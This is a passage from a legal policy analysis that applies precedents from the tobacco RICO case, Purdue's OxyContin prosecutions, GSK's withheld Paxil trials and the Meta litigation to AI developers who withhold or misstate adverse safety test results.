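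LabMD had more success by challenging the FTC's order. The Eleventh Circuit assumed that the laboratory's poor security was unfair, but threw out the order to rebuild its whole security program. The Washington Legal Foundation (2018), which had backed Wyndham in court, highlighted the judges' objection that the order contained no prohibitions and set "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". A company that breaks an order can face daily penalties, so it needs to know what the order requires. The judges suggested that a narrow order to stop employees installing unauthorised programs might have been enforceable. By the same reasoning, a court might reject an order to make a chatbot "reasonably safe" but uphold one to add a particular safeguard to conversations about self-harm.

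The Eleventh Circuit also held that unfairness must have a basis in the Constitution, a statute or the common law. The FTC's 1980 letter had treated consumer injury as sufficient by itself. The disagreement may matter little for a developer that ignores its own adverse finding, because the court was willing to assume that negligence provided that basis.

### Should the FTC make safety rules case by case?

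The remaining objection is that unfairness lets officials write safety rules one lawsuit at a time. Averitt (2024) notes in *Draft for an FTC Policy Statement* that the concept has long been hard to define precisely, and that this has caused difficulties. A developer with an 82% safety rate cannot look up whether the law requires 80% or 95%. It may not find out until the FTC sues, and perhaps not even then, since companies have settled the vast majority of the FTC's cybersecurity cases without a court ruling on the agency's theory.

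The usual reply is that Congress chose this approach deliberately, because it thought no list of unfair practices could be complete. Courts can review the FTC's decisions, and the three-part test limits what it can punish. This reply is convincing in a case like *International Harvester*. A company that knows about a serious danger its customers don't understand, and could warn them at little cost, hardly needs a regulation to know that it should. The reply is weaker when a developer has warned its users and made the obvious fixes, and the dispute is about how much safer the model should be. A statute or a formal FTC rule would settle that question better. The commissioners in *International Harvester* favoured guidelines or clearer legislation.

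### What state law adds

Some states have adopted looser tests than the federal one. Sawchak and Nelson (2012) describe how North Carolina's courts look to Section 5 decisions when applying the state's statute, and argue that the state should also require that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury.

The "unlawful" branch of California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) covers practices that break another law. Consumers who have lost money can often use it to sue over a violation even if that law gives them no right to sue. If a developer failed to make a safety report that a statute required, the UCL might provide a second way to enforce that duty, unless the legislature had ruled out such suits.

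Conduct can be unfair under the UCL without violating another law. California courts disagree about how to judge unfairness in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm against the company's reasons, some require the plaintiff to identify a policy expressed in a particular law, and others use the Section 5 test. Public officials can seek up to $2,500 for each violation, including the first, which helps explain why California chose the UCL for its suit against OpenAI.

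Other states forbid "unconscionable" practices. Texas and New Mexico define these to include taking advantage of a person's lack of knowledge, ability, experience or capacity "to a grossly unfair degree". An adverse finding about children or people in crisis fits that wording well because it can show that the company knew who was vulnerable. Unconscionability was also one of the grounds for New Mexico's verdict against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

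States often add a claim for *public nuisance*, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public. This claim can cover harm to people who never used the product. A court can also make companies pay to clean up a continuing problem, whereas consumer statutes mostly provide for injunctions, refunds and penalties. An adverse finding helps to show that the interference was unreasonable because it is evidence that the company knew about the effect on the public.

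Courts disagree about whether selling a product can be a public nuisance. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld liability against three companies because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use in homes despite knowing its dangers. The companies later settled for $305 million. Rhode Island's highest court rejected a similar claim in 2008, partly because the manufacturers no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children. The California court relied on active promotion, not just a failure to warn, so a nuisance claim there would be harder to bring against a company that had kept quiet.

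### The chatbot with no slogan

Suppose the developer in the earlier example never advertised its chatbot as safe but still had the adverse finding. At the earlier estimate of one unsafe conversation in about 1,100, a chatbot that handles 10 million conversations a month would give an unsafe reply in about 9,000 of them. If one in 1,000 of those contributed to a serious injury, there would be nine injuries a month, compared with twelve known burn victims in Harvester's entire record. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, and the FTC would need evidence for a real one, but the example shows how a tiny risk per conversation can still cause substantial injury.

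The developer might point to a notice that the chatbot "can make mistakes". Like Harvester's 1963 manual, the notice does not explain the danger, so a parent would not learn that the risk of a dangerous answer grows over a long conversation. Even a clear warning might not help a user in crisis, so the case would probably depend on whether the developer could have fixed the problem.

The result may depend on how the FTC defines the practice. If the practice is offering the chatbot at all, the benefits to millions of users could easily outweigh the injuries. If it is allowing long conversations about self-harm without a safeguard that the developer knew how to add, the benefits are much smaller. The FTC took the narrower approach with Harvester, challenging the company's failure to warn instead of the tractor's design. If the developer's engineers had proposed using a second model to check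 every reply in these conversations, at a cost of $200,000 a year, and tests had shown that this prevented most of the unsafe replies, the company would need a good reason for rejecting the proposal. It would have one if the check also made the chatbot refuse to talk to distressed people who found the conversations helpful.

If the developer had never run the longer test, the FTC could still argue that the developer had failed to generate critical safety data. But the agency would need its own evidence that injury was likely, perhaps from running the test itself.

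## Tobacco: public denial against the companies' own research

The major American cigarette companies denied what their own research showed for about half a century. By comparison, POM's advertising contradicted its own trials for a few years, and Harvester failed to explain its tractors' fuel hazard for about two decades. In 2006 Gladys Kessler, a federal trial judge in Washington, ruled that the cigarette companies' denials were fraud and set out the evidence in more than 4,000 findings of fact. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of her decision in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2009).

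### What the companies knew and what they said

In 1953, as the public grew worried about smoking and health, the presidents of five cigarette companies met to plan a response. They hired a public relations firm and agreed not to advertise their own cigarettes as less risky than a competitor's. On January 4, 1954, the industry published a full-page advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million people, according to *Jan. 4, 1954*, a document in an online archive of industry papers. In it, the companies said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promised to pay for research by independent scientists.

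By then the companies had documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke, according to the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*. Yet for more than forty years they maintained that the link between smoking and disease was an open question. A senior Philip Morris executive later explained that the aim was to give smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking".

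The D.C. Circuit repeated many of Kessler's examples:

| Subject | Inside the industry | In public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer | Reynolds scientists called the presence of carcinogens in cigarettes "now well established" | 28 years later, Reynolds called the link between smoking and disease "an open controversy" |
| Pregnancy | 1969: Philip Morris's head of research informed its president, Joseph Cullman, about the risk | 1971: Cullman denied on television that smoking endangered pregnant women or their infants |
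| Nicotine | 1963: Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that the company sold "an addictive drug" | 1982: The Tobacco Institute compared smokers' attachment to a fondness for tennis, candy or hamburgers |
| Nicotine | 1991: A Reynolds report said, "We are basically in the nicotine business" | 1994: A Tobacco Institute official said on television that there was "no chemical addiction" |

The pregnancy example is the most damaging, because the same man received the information and made the denial. In the nicotine examples, the author and the speaker worked for different organisations. The Tobacco Institute was a trade group the companies had created and funded, so the government needed a legal theory connecting it to them.

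In April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. In the fraud case, Kessler excluded six alleged acts of fraud that consisted of testimony to Congress, under a free-speech doctrine that protects attempts to influence the government. The appeals court said the doctrine does not protect deliberate falsehoods, but it did not decide whether she was right to exclude those six acts. An AI executive's assurance to Congress may therefore be harder to punish as fraud than the same assurance in an advertisement.

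### Why the government used a racketeering law

The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999. According to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, two of its four claims sought to recover money it had spent on medical care. Judge Kessler dismissed those claims in 2000. The two that survived relied on the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a 1970 law that Congress wrote mainly to fight organised crime.

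RICO let the government present fifty years of statements by several companies as a single scheme. The government had to prove that the companies formed an *enterprise*, a group with a common purpose and some continuing organisation, and that each defendant took part through a *pattern* of at least two crimes. The crimes here were mail and wire fraud, which require a scheme to defraud and a letter or transmission that furthers it. Even an accurate letter about research funding can count if the research is part of the scheme.

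The government alleged 148 such acts, and Kessler listed 108 that it had proved. After a nine-month trial with nearly 14,000 exhibits, she found that the companies had falsely denied that:

- smoking causes disease
- nicotine is addictive
- they controlled nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted
- they marketed to young people
- secondhand smoke causes disease

She also found that they had misrepresented light cigarettes and suppressed research and documents. Company lawyers controlled some of the research and tried to keep parts of it secret by claiming legal privilege. The government failed to prove that the companies had deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes.

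Philip Morris and its parent company, Altria, said neither the law nor the trial evidence supported the ruling, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. On appeal, however, the companies' lawyer told the judges that the companies were not challenging any finding of fact.

The D.C. Circuit upheld liability for all the manufacturers that appealed. It ordered two trade groups dismissed from the case because they no longer existed. It did not review the findings on youth marketing because none of Kessler's orders depended on them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

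### Whose knowledge counts

Mail and wire fraud require an intent to deceive, which is hard to prove against a large company because a scientist may know about a danger while the president, who makes the public statement, does not. Under the theory of *collective intent*, a court could combine the scientist's knowledge with the president's statement and conclude that the company had lied. The companies accused Kessler of using this theory.

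The D.C. Circuit doubted that the theory was sound, but upheld the finding of intent on the narrower ground of the state of mind of the officers and employees who made, ordered or approved each statement. The government did not have to produce a confession, or even a memo that the speaker had read. The court was willing to infer intent if a company's research repeatedly supported a conclusion, the company accepted it in internal memos, and a senior official then told the public the opposite. It also held that reckless disregard for the truth was enough.

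The government had a great deal of this evidence. In 1977, for example, a Philip Morris lawyer warned Cullman that research funded by several of the companies had concluded that cigarette smoke causes emphysema. William Farone, a scientist who worked at Philip Morris for eighteen years, testified that he had never spoken to a scientist there who denied that smoking causes disease.

For the chatbot developer in the earlier example, a single 82% result in a researcher's folder would not show that the chief executive lied about the "99%" slogan. The case would be much stronger if the company had repeated the test several times, its safety team had begun to treat the weakness as established, and executives had changed their product plans because of it. The FTC would need none of this evidence if it sought only an order to stop the advertising.

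The cigarette companies also argued that their denials could not have been material because the public already knew that smoking was dangerous. The court replied that a statement is material if a reasonable buyer would consider its subject important, even if the buyer would not believe the statement. A developer would therefore gain little by arguing that the public has already read about dangerous chatbots.

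### Light cigarettes and the smoking machine

Tar and nicotine ratings came from a machine that smoked every cigarette with puffs of a fixed size at fixed intervals, which made brands easy to compare. In 1966 the FTC told cigarette companies they could publish the results of the standard test as factual statements.

Unlike the machine, someone who is addicted to nicotine will try to get the usual amount from weaker cigarettes by puffing more often, inhaling more deeply or smoking more of them. Some smokers also cover the ventilation holes with their fingers or lips, usually without realising it. Researchers call these changes *compensation*.

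Suppose the machine measures 15 mg of tar and 1.0 mg of nicotine from a regular cigarette, and 9 mg of tar and 0.6 mg of nicotine from a light one. On paper, the light cigarette has 40% less tar. A smoker who wants the usual 1.0 mg of nicotine must draw 1.0 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as much smoke from it, and so takes in

9 mg × 1.67 ≈ 15 mg of tar.

The reduction has disappeared. If the light cigarette supplied only 0.5 mg of nicotine for the same 9 mg of tar, the smoker would need twice as much smoke and would take in 18 mg of tar, more than from the regular cigarette. These figures are invented and hold only if smokers compensate fully, which not all do. But they show why the D.C. Circuit could describe light cigarettes as no less harmful than regular ones and possibly more so.

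The companies knew about compensation. In a 1978 memo about its own research, a British American Tobacco company acknowledged that most habitual smokers compensate, and that those who switch to a weaker brand take in more tar to get the same nicotine. Farone testified that Philip Morris knew more about compensation than outside scientists, including the government's, and that his supervisors tried to keep the company from acknowledging it publicly. The companies also studied how to design light cigarettes that would satisfy addicted smokers and still produce low machine readings. They promoted these brands to smokers who were worried about their health or thinking of quitting.

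The companies defended the word "light" in three ways. They argued that the FTC had approved it, but the FTC had allowed them to publish test results, not to imply that a cigarette was safer. They argued that it was literally true because it described the machine's ratings, but some light cigarettes had higher ratings than regular cigarettes the same company sold under other brands. They also compared light cigarettes to low-fat cookies, arguing that everyone knows eating more cookies means eating more fat. The court rejected the comparison because smokers compensate for lower nicotine largely subconsciously.

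Smokers also challenged light cigarettes under state consumer law, which did not require them to prove racketeering. Smokers of Marlboro Lights and Cambridge Lights sued Philip Morris and Altria under Maine's Unfair Trade Practices Act. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good*, the trial judge ruled that the federal cigarette labelling law blocked the suit, but an appeals court disagreed. In 2008 the Supreme Court allowed the case to continue by five votes to four. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority in *Altria Grp., Inc. v. Good* that neither the labelling law nor the FTC's decisions on tar and nicotine prevented Maine from enforcing its rules against deception. The justices did not decide whether the advertising had deceived anyone.

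In December 2005, the Illinois Supreme Court threw out a $10.1 billion verdict that smokers had won over light cigarettes, as CSP Daily News' *Cigarette Makers Lose Lawsuit* noted. The court concluded that the FTC had authorised the terms. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that view of the agency's actions three years later.

An AI safety benchmark can fail in the same way as the smoking machine. It gives every model the same prompts under the same conditions, which makes comparisons fair, but those conditions may not resemble ordinary use. Anthropic's published results for Opus 4.1 showed such a gap between single messages and longer conversations. A developer that knew of such a gap and advertised only the single-message score as proof that its chatbot was "safe" would be making much the same claim as the makers of light cigarettes.

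The comparison is inexact because addicted smokers made up for missing nicotine, so the smoking machine's error ran in a predictable direction. A benchmark can be wrong in either direction, and one with unusually hostile prompts may make a model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. A developer needs evidence about how people use its product to tell which way the benchmark is wrong.

### What the companies had to do

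State attorneys general had sued the companies in the mid-1990s to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The Master Settlement Agreement of 1998 resolved most of these cases. Five of the companies in the federal case agreed with 46 states and the District of Columbia to stop marketing to young people and to stop misrepresenting the health effects of smoking. They also agreed to pay the states, stop advertising with cartoon characters and billboards, and dissolve three joint organisations. The other four states settled separately.

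The companies argued that the agreement made further court orders unnecessary. But two days after signing it, Lorillard's general counsel wrote to three other companies about a plan to revive one of the organisations, the Center for Indoor Air Research. In 2000 Philip Morris started a research program with the same offices, telephone numbers and board as the old center. Kessler found that most of the companies were likely to commit fraud again. Liggett was the exception among the manufacturers. It had admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and had helped the government's lawyers. Kessler imposed no orders on it.

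The government also wanted the companies to hand over their profits from the fraud, a remedy called *disgorgement*. RICO allows a court to issue orders that "prevent and restrain" violations, and the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2005 that taking past profits does not qualify, so the companies did not have to give up any of those profits in this case. The government then asked for $130 billion over 25 years for a program to help people stop smoking, and later reduced its total demand to $14.5 billion, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. Kessler found fifty years of deception but refused this too, and the appeals court agreed that such a program would address the effects of old fraud instead of preventing new fraud.

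Kessler did order them to stop using terms such as "light" and "low tar", to open their litigation documents to the public, and to publish *corrective statements* in newspapers, on television, on their websites, with cigarette packs and in shops. The statements had to cover the health effects of smoking, addiction, light cigarettes, the manipulation of nicotine, and secondhand smoke.

The D.C. Circuit approved most of the plan in 2009 but required the statements to be purely factual and uncontroversial. It set aside the shop displays because Kessler had not considered what they would cost retailers. It also told her to reconsider how the plan applied to the companies' subsidiaries, their activities abroad and one holding company.

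The parties then spent years fighting over the wording. In *United States v. Philip Morris U.S. Inc* (2015), the D.C. Circuit rejected an introduction announcing that the companies had deliberately deceived the public, because it described past misconduct and RICO allowed only orders that would prevent more of it. The dispute returned to the appeals court in 2017. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, the newspaper and television advertisements ran in 2017 and 2018. Signs did not have to appear in about 200,000 shops until October 2023, seventeen years after Kessler's order.

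### How far the case applies to AI

The comparison with the tobacco industry, which lawyers suing Meta have made, has serious limits when applied to AI companies. The cigarette companies agreed on a common position and paid joint organisations to promote it for decades. AI developers have often publicised their own products' failures, as OpenAI did when it acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. A company can still mislead people after making such admissions, but they make it harder to prove that it planned to conceal the danger.

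RICO is also a poor fit for a single developer that misleads customers through its own staff, because the defendant has to be distinct from the enterprise whose affairs it conducts. Several developers making similar safety claims would not automatically form an enterprise. The government would have to show that they worked together towards a common fraudulent purpose, and that each took part in a pattern of fraud. State consumer laws like Maine's are a more practical route.

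The science is also less settled for AI. By the time of the trial, researchers had studied smoking and disease for half a century, whereas an AI developer may have a single new test of a model it will soon replace.

A developer cannot always rely on scientific uncertainty as a defense. The cigarette companies argued that their statements about secondhand smoke were honest opinions, since Judge Kessler had found no scientific consensus on the danger before 1986. The D.C. Circuit replied that the question was what the companies themselves knew. For example, the Tobacco Institute claimed that a 1981 study linking secondhand smoke to lung cancer contained a statistical error. Industry consultants said the institute knew at the time that there was no such error and that the study was correct. An AI developer could face similar trouble if it publicly dismissed an outside test result that its own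 researchers had privately confirmed.

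## Drug makers: the opioid cases and the withheld Paxil trials

Before a company can sell a new drug, it has to show its test results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Cigarette makers had no such duty during the decades of the tobacco fraud. Drug makers' adverse findings therefore often reach the government, and legal disputes tend to concern what the companies told doctors. Purdue, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty to crimes under federal drug law. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which made the antidepressant Paxil, was sued under a fraud statute that also covers companies in other industries.

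### What Purdue told doctors about OxyContin

OxyContin releases the opioid oxycodone slowly, so patients take it every twelve hours. Purdue's application to the FDA included studies showing that OxyContin was as safe and effective as ordinary oxycodone taken every six hours, but the company had no study showing that it was less addictive. One FDA reviewer wrote, "I would not allow a 'better' claim." The FDA approved the drug in December 1995.

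Purdue had a commercial reason to make a "better" claim anyway. In early 1995 it had market research from focus groups of forty doctors, some of whom worried about addiction and abuse. In an *Agreed Statement of Facts* (2007), filed in a Virginia federal court, the Purdue Frederick Company, one of several related Purdue companies, admitted that some of its supervisors and employees, "with the intent to defraud or mislead", had marketed OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers.

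| Subject | What sales staff told some doctors | What Purdue had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injection | It was harder to extract the oxycodone for injection | Its own study, in which about 68% of the oxycodone could be extracted from a 10 mg tablet |
| Euphoria | OxyContin caused less of a high than fast-acting opioids | No clinical study showing less abuse or addiction, and an FDA review suggesting similar opioid effects |
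| Withdrawal | Patients taking under 60 mg a day could always stop abruptly without symptoms | A review listing 11 patients, in a study of 106, with possible withdrawal symptoms |
| Abuse | Doctors could use OxyContin to "weed out" addicts | Reports by March 2000 of abuse and illegal resale in different communities |

Purdue had already dropped part of the euphoria claim once. In 1995, it sent the FDA draft advertising with the claim that OxyContin caused fewer "peaks and valleys" in blood levels than ordinary oxycodone. The FDA suggested adding ordinary oxycodone to the advertisement's graph so that readers could check the comparison. Purdue replied that it had deleted the phrase. But in December 1998, a pharmacist hired by Purdue told its district sales managers that OxyContin had significantly fewer peaks and troughs, and showed them a graph that differed from the one based on Purdue's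 clinical data. From about 1999, Purdue let some new sales representatives draw their own graphs during training.

The evidence on withdrawal built up more gradually, from a study of arthritis patients who took low doses and stopped for short periods. In 1999 a British affiliate sent Purdue an analysis listing eight of these patients with possible withdrawal symptoms. The analysts cautioned that some symptoms might reflect returning pain, but thought it safer to report too many cases than too few. In March 2000, a journal article that Purdue staff helped write nevertheless suggested that patients on less than 60 mg a day could stop taking the drug without tapering the dose. In June, Purdue sent the article to its entire sales force with a "marketing tip" repeating that point.

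In February 2001, Purdue received the review that listed eleven patients. An employee asked a supervisor whether to write up the data or whether that would "add to the current negative press". The supervisor decided against it. Between receiving the review and the end of June, Purdue sent sales representatives another 10,615 copies of the article. The symptoms had more than one possible explanation, and Purdue could have told doctors so, but that uncertainty did not justify its sales staff promising that patients could *always* stop safely.

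The FDA approved a statement in OxyContin's package insert that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Some Purdue sales representatives also exaggerated this statement, telling doctors it meant that the drug caused no "buzz" and was less addictive. The FDA's approval of the cautious statement did not protect Purdue when its staff made the stronger claim.

### Misbranding and the 2007 guilty pleas

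The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes it a crime to ship a misbranded drug across state lines, and a drug is misbranded if its labelling is misleading in any respect. Labelling includes brochures and article reprints that sales representatives hand to doctors. It can mislead by leaving out a material fact about the consequences of using the drug, even if that fact would not correct anything the company has said. The Act therefore covers some omissions that the FTC would not treat as half-truths.

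Misbranding is a misdemeanour even if nobody intended it, and a felony if the company meant to defraud or mislead. Purdue pleaded guilty to the felony, and three current or former executives pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour: the former president, Michael Friedman, the chief legal officer, Howard Udell, and the former chief scientific officer, Paul Goldenheim. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the three knew about the false claims, because they were guilty as "responsible corporate officers", people with the authority to prevent a violation or promptly correct it.

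Some defence lawyers thought this went too far. Mays argued in *The Crime of Doing Nothing* that prosecutors had previously brought this misdemeanour charge only against executives who were personally responsible for the problem or at least on notice of it. The article came from a law firm that had defended Purdue.

Purdue agreed to pay $600 million, which was about 21% of the $2.8 billion it had received from OxyContin sales between January 1996 and June 2001. As Judge James Jones explained in *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc* (2007), the criminal fine was only $500,000, the legal maximum. Most of the rest consisted of:

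- $276.1 million that Purdue forfeited to the federal government
- $160 million to settle federal and state governments' civil claims
- $130 million to settle private claims, with no upper limit if those claims cost more

The executives agreed to pay another $34.5 million between them. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia, in *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (2007), gave the total as $634,515,475. Each executive could have gone to prison for up to a year. Jones said it was a close question whether to accept an agreement without prison, but did so because the government had not proved that the executives knew about the wrongdoing.

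After Purdue pleaded guilty, patients suing it still faced their main problem, proving that the false marketing had caused their injuries. Jones noted that courts had consistently rejected their claims for lack of this proof. In one Texas case, the doctor testified that a stronger warning would not have changed the decision to prescribe OxyContin. Purdue argued that insurers seeking their money back would each have to identify a doctor whom a sales representative had misled, then show that the doctor would otherwise have prescribed something cheaper. Jones did not adopt every step of this argument, but he agreed that working out who was owed what could take months or years, and he ordered no further restitution.

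### The 2020 plea and the bankruptcy settlement

Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to three more felonies in November 2020. In *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* (2020), the U.S. Department of Justice describes a scheme that began in May 2007, the same month as the earlier guilty pleas. Purdue told the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) that it had an effective program to keep its opioids off the black market, while it was still marketing them to more than 100 healthcare providers whom it had good reason to suspect of supplying drug abusers. Purdue also admitted paying two doctors to write more prescriptions and paying an electronic health records company to promote its drugs.

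Purdue's false statement to the DEA was about its safeguards, not the pills themselves. An AI developer could make a similar false statement by telling a regulator that it blocks dangerous users when its own monitoring shows that many get through.

On April 28, 2026, a federal court sentenced Purdue to a $3.544 billion fine and $2 billion in forfeiture, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* (2026). A civil settlement brought the federal penalties to about $8.3 billion. The government agreed to collect only $225 million, less than 3% of that, so that more of Purdue's money could go to states, local governments and others suing the company, as Mulvihill (2026) reported in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*. Prosecutors charged no individuals.

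Purdue had filed for bankruptcy in 2019. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected an earlier settlement because it would have protected the Sackler family, who owned Purdue, from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to give up their claims. A revised plan took effect on May 1, 2026, according to Purdue Pharma's *Notice of (I) Occurrence of Effective Date* (2026). It provides about $7.4 billion in cash and possibly $500 million more, according to *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring*, by Purdue's law firm, Davis Polk. The Sacklers are to contribute up to $7 billion over 15 years, including $1.5 billion they paid when the plan took effect. Individual victims will share up to $865 million, and Mulvihill reported that each is expected to receive about $8,000 to $16,000.

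A new company, Knoa Pharma, has taken over Purdue's business and does not have to maximise profits. The settlement also requires the release of millions of internal Purdue documents. Victims who did not agree to release the Sacklers can still sue the family for wronging them directly, but cannot bring claims that belonged to Purdue. In July 2026 the family asked the bankruptcy court to stop a Texas lawsuit that appeared to be the first test of this distinction, according to Debtwire's *Sackler family moves to enjoin Purdue Pharma-related litigation* (2026).

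### Why Oklahoma and California plaintiffs lost

Oklahoma sued three opioid manufacturers in 2017 for deceptive marketing. It settled with two of them and dropped every claim against the third, Johnson & Johnson, except public nuisance. After a 33-day trial, a judge ordered the company to pay $572 million to fund one year of the state's plan to address the opioid crisis. He later corrected a calculation error, which reduced the award to $465 million, according to Product Law Perspective's *Oklahoma Supreme Court Sets Aside $465 Million Public Nuisance Opioid Verdict* (2021).

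Clausen Miller's *Pain-killer* recounts that the judge had found the company's marketing false and misleading. But the Oklahoma Supreme Court (2021) reversed the decision because the state's nuisance law did not cover making, marketing or selling products. The vote was five to one, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2021), which notes that nuisance law had traditionally dealt with local disturbances involving land. The majority also worried that plaintiffs would turn ordinary product liability cases into nuisance cases. Justice James Edmondson dissented, arguing that the majority had read the statute too narrowly.

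California's case failed for different reasons. Three counties and the city of Oakland sued Johnson & Johnson and other manufacturers for false advertising, unfair competition and public nuisance. In late 2021, after a trial, Judge Peter Wilson ruled that the plaintiffs had not proved the marketing was false or misleading. He also rejected the nuisance claim because they had not shown that the marketing caused medically inappropriate prescriptions. Some of the increase in prescriptions could have come from doctors treating pain properly.

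A state suing an AI developer could avoid Oklahoma's problem by keeping a consumer protection claim in the case. California's problem would be harder to avoid. There, even well-documented harm across a population could not prove that a particular advertisement was misleading. If teenagers' mental health declined after a chatbot became popular, the state would still need to show what the developer claimed and why the claim was wrong.

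### The Paxil trials

New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud in June 2004. According to KFF Health News' *New York Attorney General Sues GlaxoSmithKline Over Alleged Concealment of Paxil Trials* (2004), the Wall Street Journal described it as the first suit based on the argument that suppressing negative trial results was illegal.

The FDA had approved Paxil for adults but not for children. Doctors could still prescribe it to children if they judged it appropriate, and in 2002 they wrote about 2.1 million such prescriptions. Spitzer argued that doctors could not make that judgment properly because GSK had publicised favourable evidence and withheld unfavourable evidence. In its *Complaint* (2004), the New York Attorney General described three trials that compared Paxil with a placebo in children and adolescents with depression:

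| Trial | Did Paxil work better than placebo? | "Emotional lability" with Paxil | With placebo | Publication before the suit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 329 | Not on either main measure, but yes on three of five secondary measures | 6.5% | 1.1% | Journal article |
| 377 | No | 4.4% | 3.2% | Presented at a 1999 medical convention, but no journal article |
| 701 | No; placebo did better on the main measure | 3.6% | 1.4% | No journal article |

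GSK recorded suicidal thoughts and acts under "emotional lability", a category that also included mood swings and crying. The percentages therefore do not measure suicide risk directly, and those for trial 701 cover only participants who stayed for its final stages. New York alleged that certain behaviours possibly related to suicide were about twice as common with Paxil across the three trials.

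According to the complaint, a 1998 internal document set a target to "effectively manage the dissemination of these data" and limit any commercial damage. It recommended publishing an article on trial 329. GSK later sent the article to all sales representatives selling Paxil, with a memo claiming that it demonstrated "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety" in adolescents. The memo told the representatives not to show the article to doctors, but New York argued that GSK had no reason to send it to them except for use with doctors.

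GSK also sent letters to doctors who asked about prescribing Paxil to children. New York alleged that the letters sent in November 2001 and January 2003 omitted trial 701 but included positive studies that had no placebo group. One letter gave the rate of emotional lability among patients taking Paxil in trial 329 but not the much lower rate in the placebo group.

GSK's press releases in Britain and the United States also differed. On June 10, 2003, GSK told the British public that it had seen a difference between Paxil and placebo in suicidal thinking or attempts, particularly among adolescents. Nine days later, its American press release said there was no evidence of an increased risk in adults and that nobody in the children's trials had died by suicide. New York objected that GSK had left out the finding about adolescents, so the state did not need to prove either American statement false.

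New York brought the suit under Executive Law § 63(12), which covers repeated or persistent business fraud, including the suppression of material facts. The state argued that GSK had deceived doctors whether or not the missing results would have changed their prescriptions. It could therefore avoid having to show what doctors would have done with better information, a requirement that had defeated many of Purdue's patients.

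American Medical News (2004) reported that GSK called the accusations "unfounded" and said it was settling to avoid the cost of defending itself. Its spokeswoman told CBS News that it had already released the data through posters, letters to doctors and meetings. The law firm Reed Smith (2005) added that GSK had given the FDA all its paediatric trial results. This is a reasonable answer to a charge of complete secrecy, but a less convincing defence of what GSK told doctors, because someone who read only the published article would not have known that two other trials had failed.

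The FDA had also pointed out that a drug may work even if a trial fails to show a benefit. GSK could have explained this to doctors when it reported the negative trials. In 2003, the company told European regulators that children with depression should not take Paxil, because the possible risk outweighed the evidence of benefit.

GSK settled in August 2004, less than three months after New York sued, so no court decided whether its selective publication was fraud. It paid $2.5 million, under 5% of the $55 million that New York estimated it had earned in 2002 from American Paxil sales for children's mood disorders. GSK also agreed to publish summaries of its trials in a public register, with terms set out in the Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure* (2004):

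- For trials completed between December 27, 2000, and the settlement, GSK had until the end of 2005.
- The same deadline applied to older trials if the results were likely to matter to doctors' decisions.
- For ongoing trials of drugs already on sale, GSK generally had ten months after completion.
- GSK had to advertise the register in seven medical journals.

Sixteen days after New York sued, GSK announced its own plan for a clinical trials register. *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register* (Dyer, 2004) reported that the register opened two weeks after the settlement. The settlement made publication enforceable and specified what GSK had to publish, when, and how it had to tell doctors.

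### Applying the drug cases to AI

New York's argument against GSK did not depend on drug law. Suppose the chatbot developer from the earlier example sends schools a report that includes its 99% result for single messages but leaves out its 82% result for long conversations. School officials, like doctors, choose products for other people and need balanced evidence. Showing the 82% result to a government tester might not be enough, because New York sued GSK even though the FDA had the unpublished trials.

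It may be harder to prove that an AI developer published its results selectively. GSK had chosen its two main measures for trial 329 before the trial began, so New York could point out that Paxil had failed on both. But AI developers often change their prompts and grading methods as they learn more. A plaintiff would have a stronger case if the developer had settled on a test in advance and dropped it only after seeing the score.

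The criminal case against Purdue is harder to apply to AI because it depended on drug law, under which breaking labelling rules can be a crime. Section 5 does not make executives criminally liable for misleading claims they did not know about. But misbranding law also covers medical devices, which can include software. A developer that sold its chatbot as a treatment for depression might come under the same criminal law as Purdue, even if selling the same model as a general assistant would not bring it under that law.

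## Social media: Meta's internal research in court

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in 2021. She gave them to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Wall Street Journal, and that October she told a Senate subcommittee that Facebook was hiding what it knew about its effects on young people. On a 2019 slide, company researchers had written that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

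Facebook, which soon renamed itself Meta, said the figure covered only girls who already had body image issues. Its researchers had asked about twelve problems, and on eleven of them, girls who were struggling were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it made things worse. Some of the research involved only about 40 teenagers. These are fair points about one slide, but the lawsuits that followed drew on a much larger set of documents. Drug makers must show their trial results to a regulator, but Facebook had no such obligation for this research, so outsiders would probably not have seen it without Haugen or a court order.

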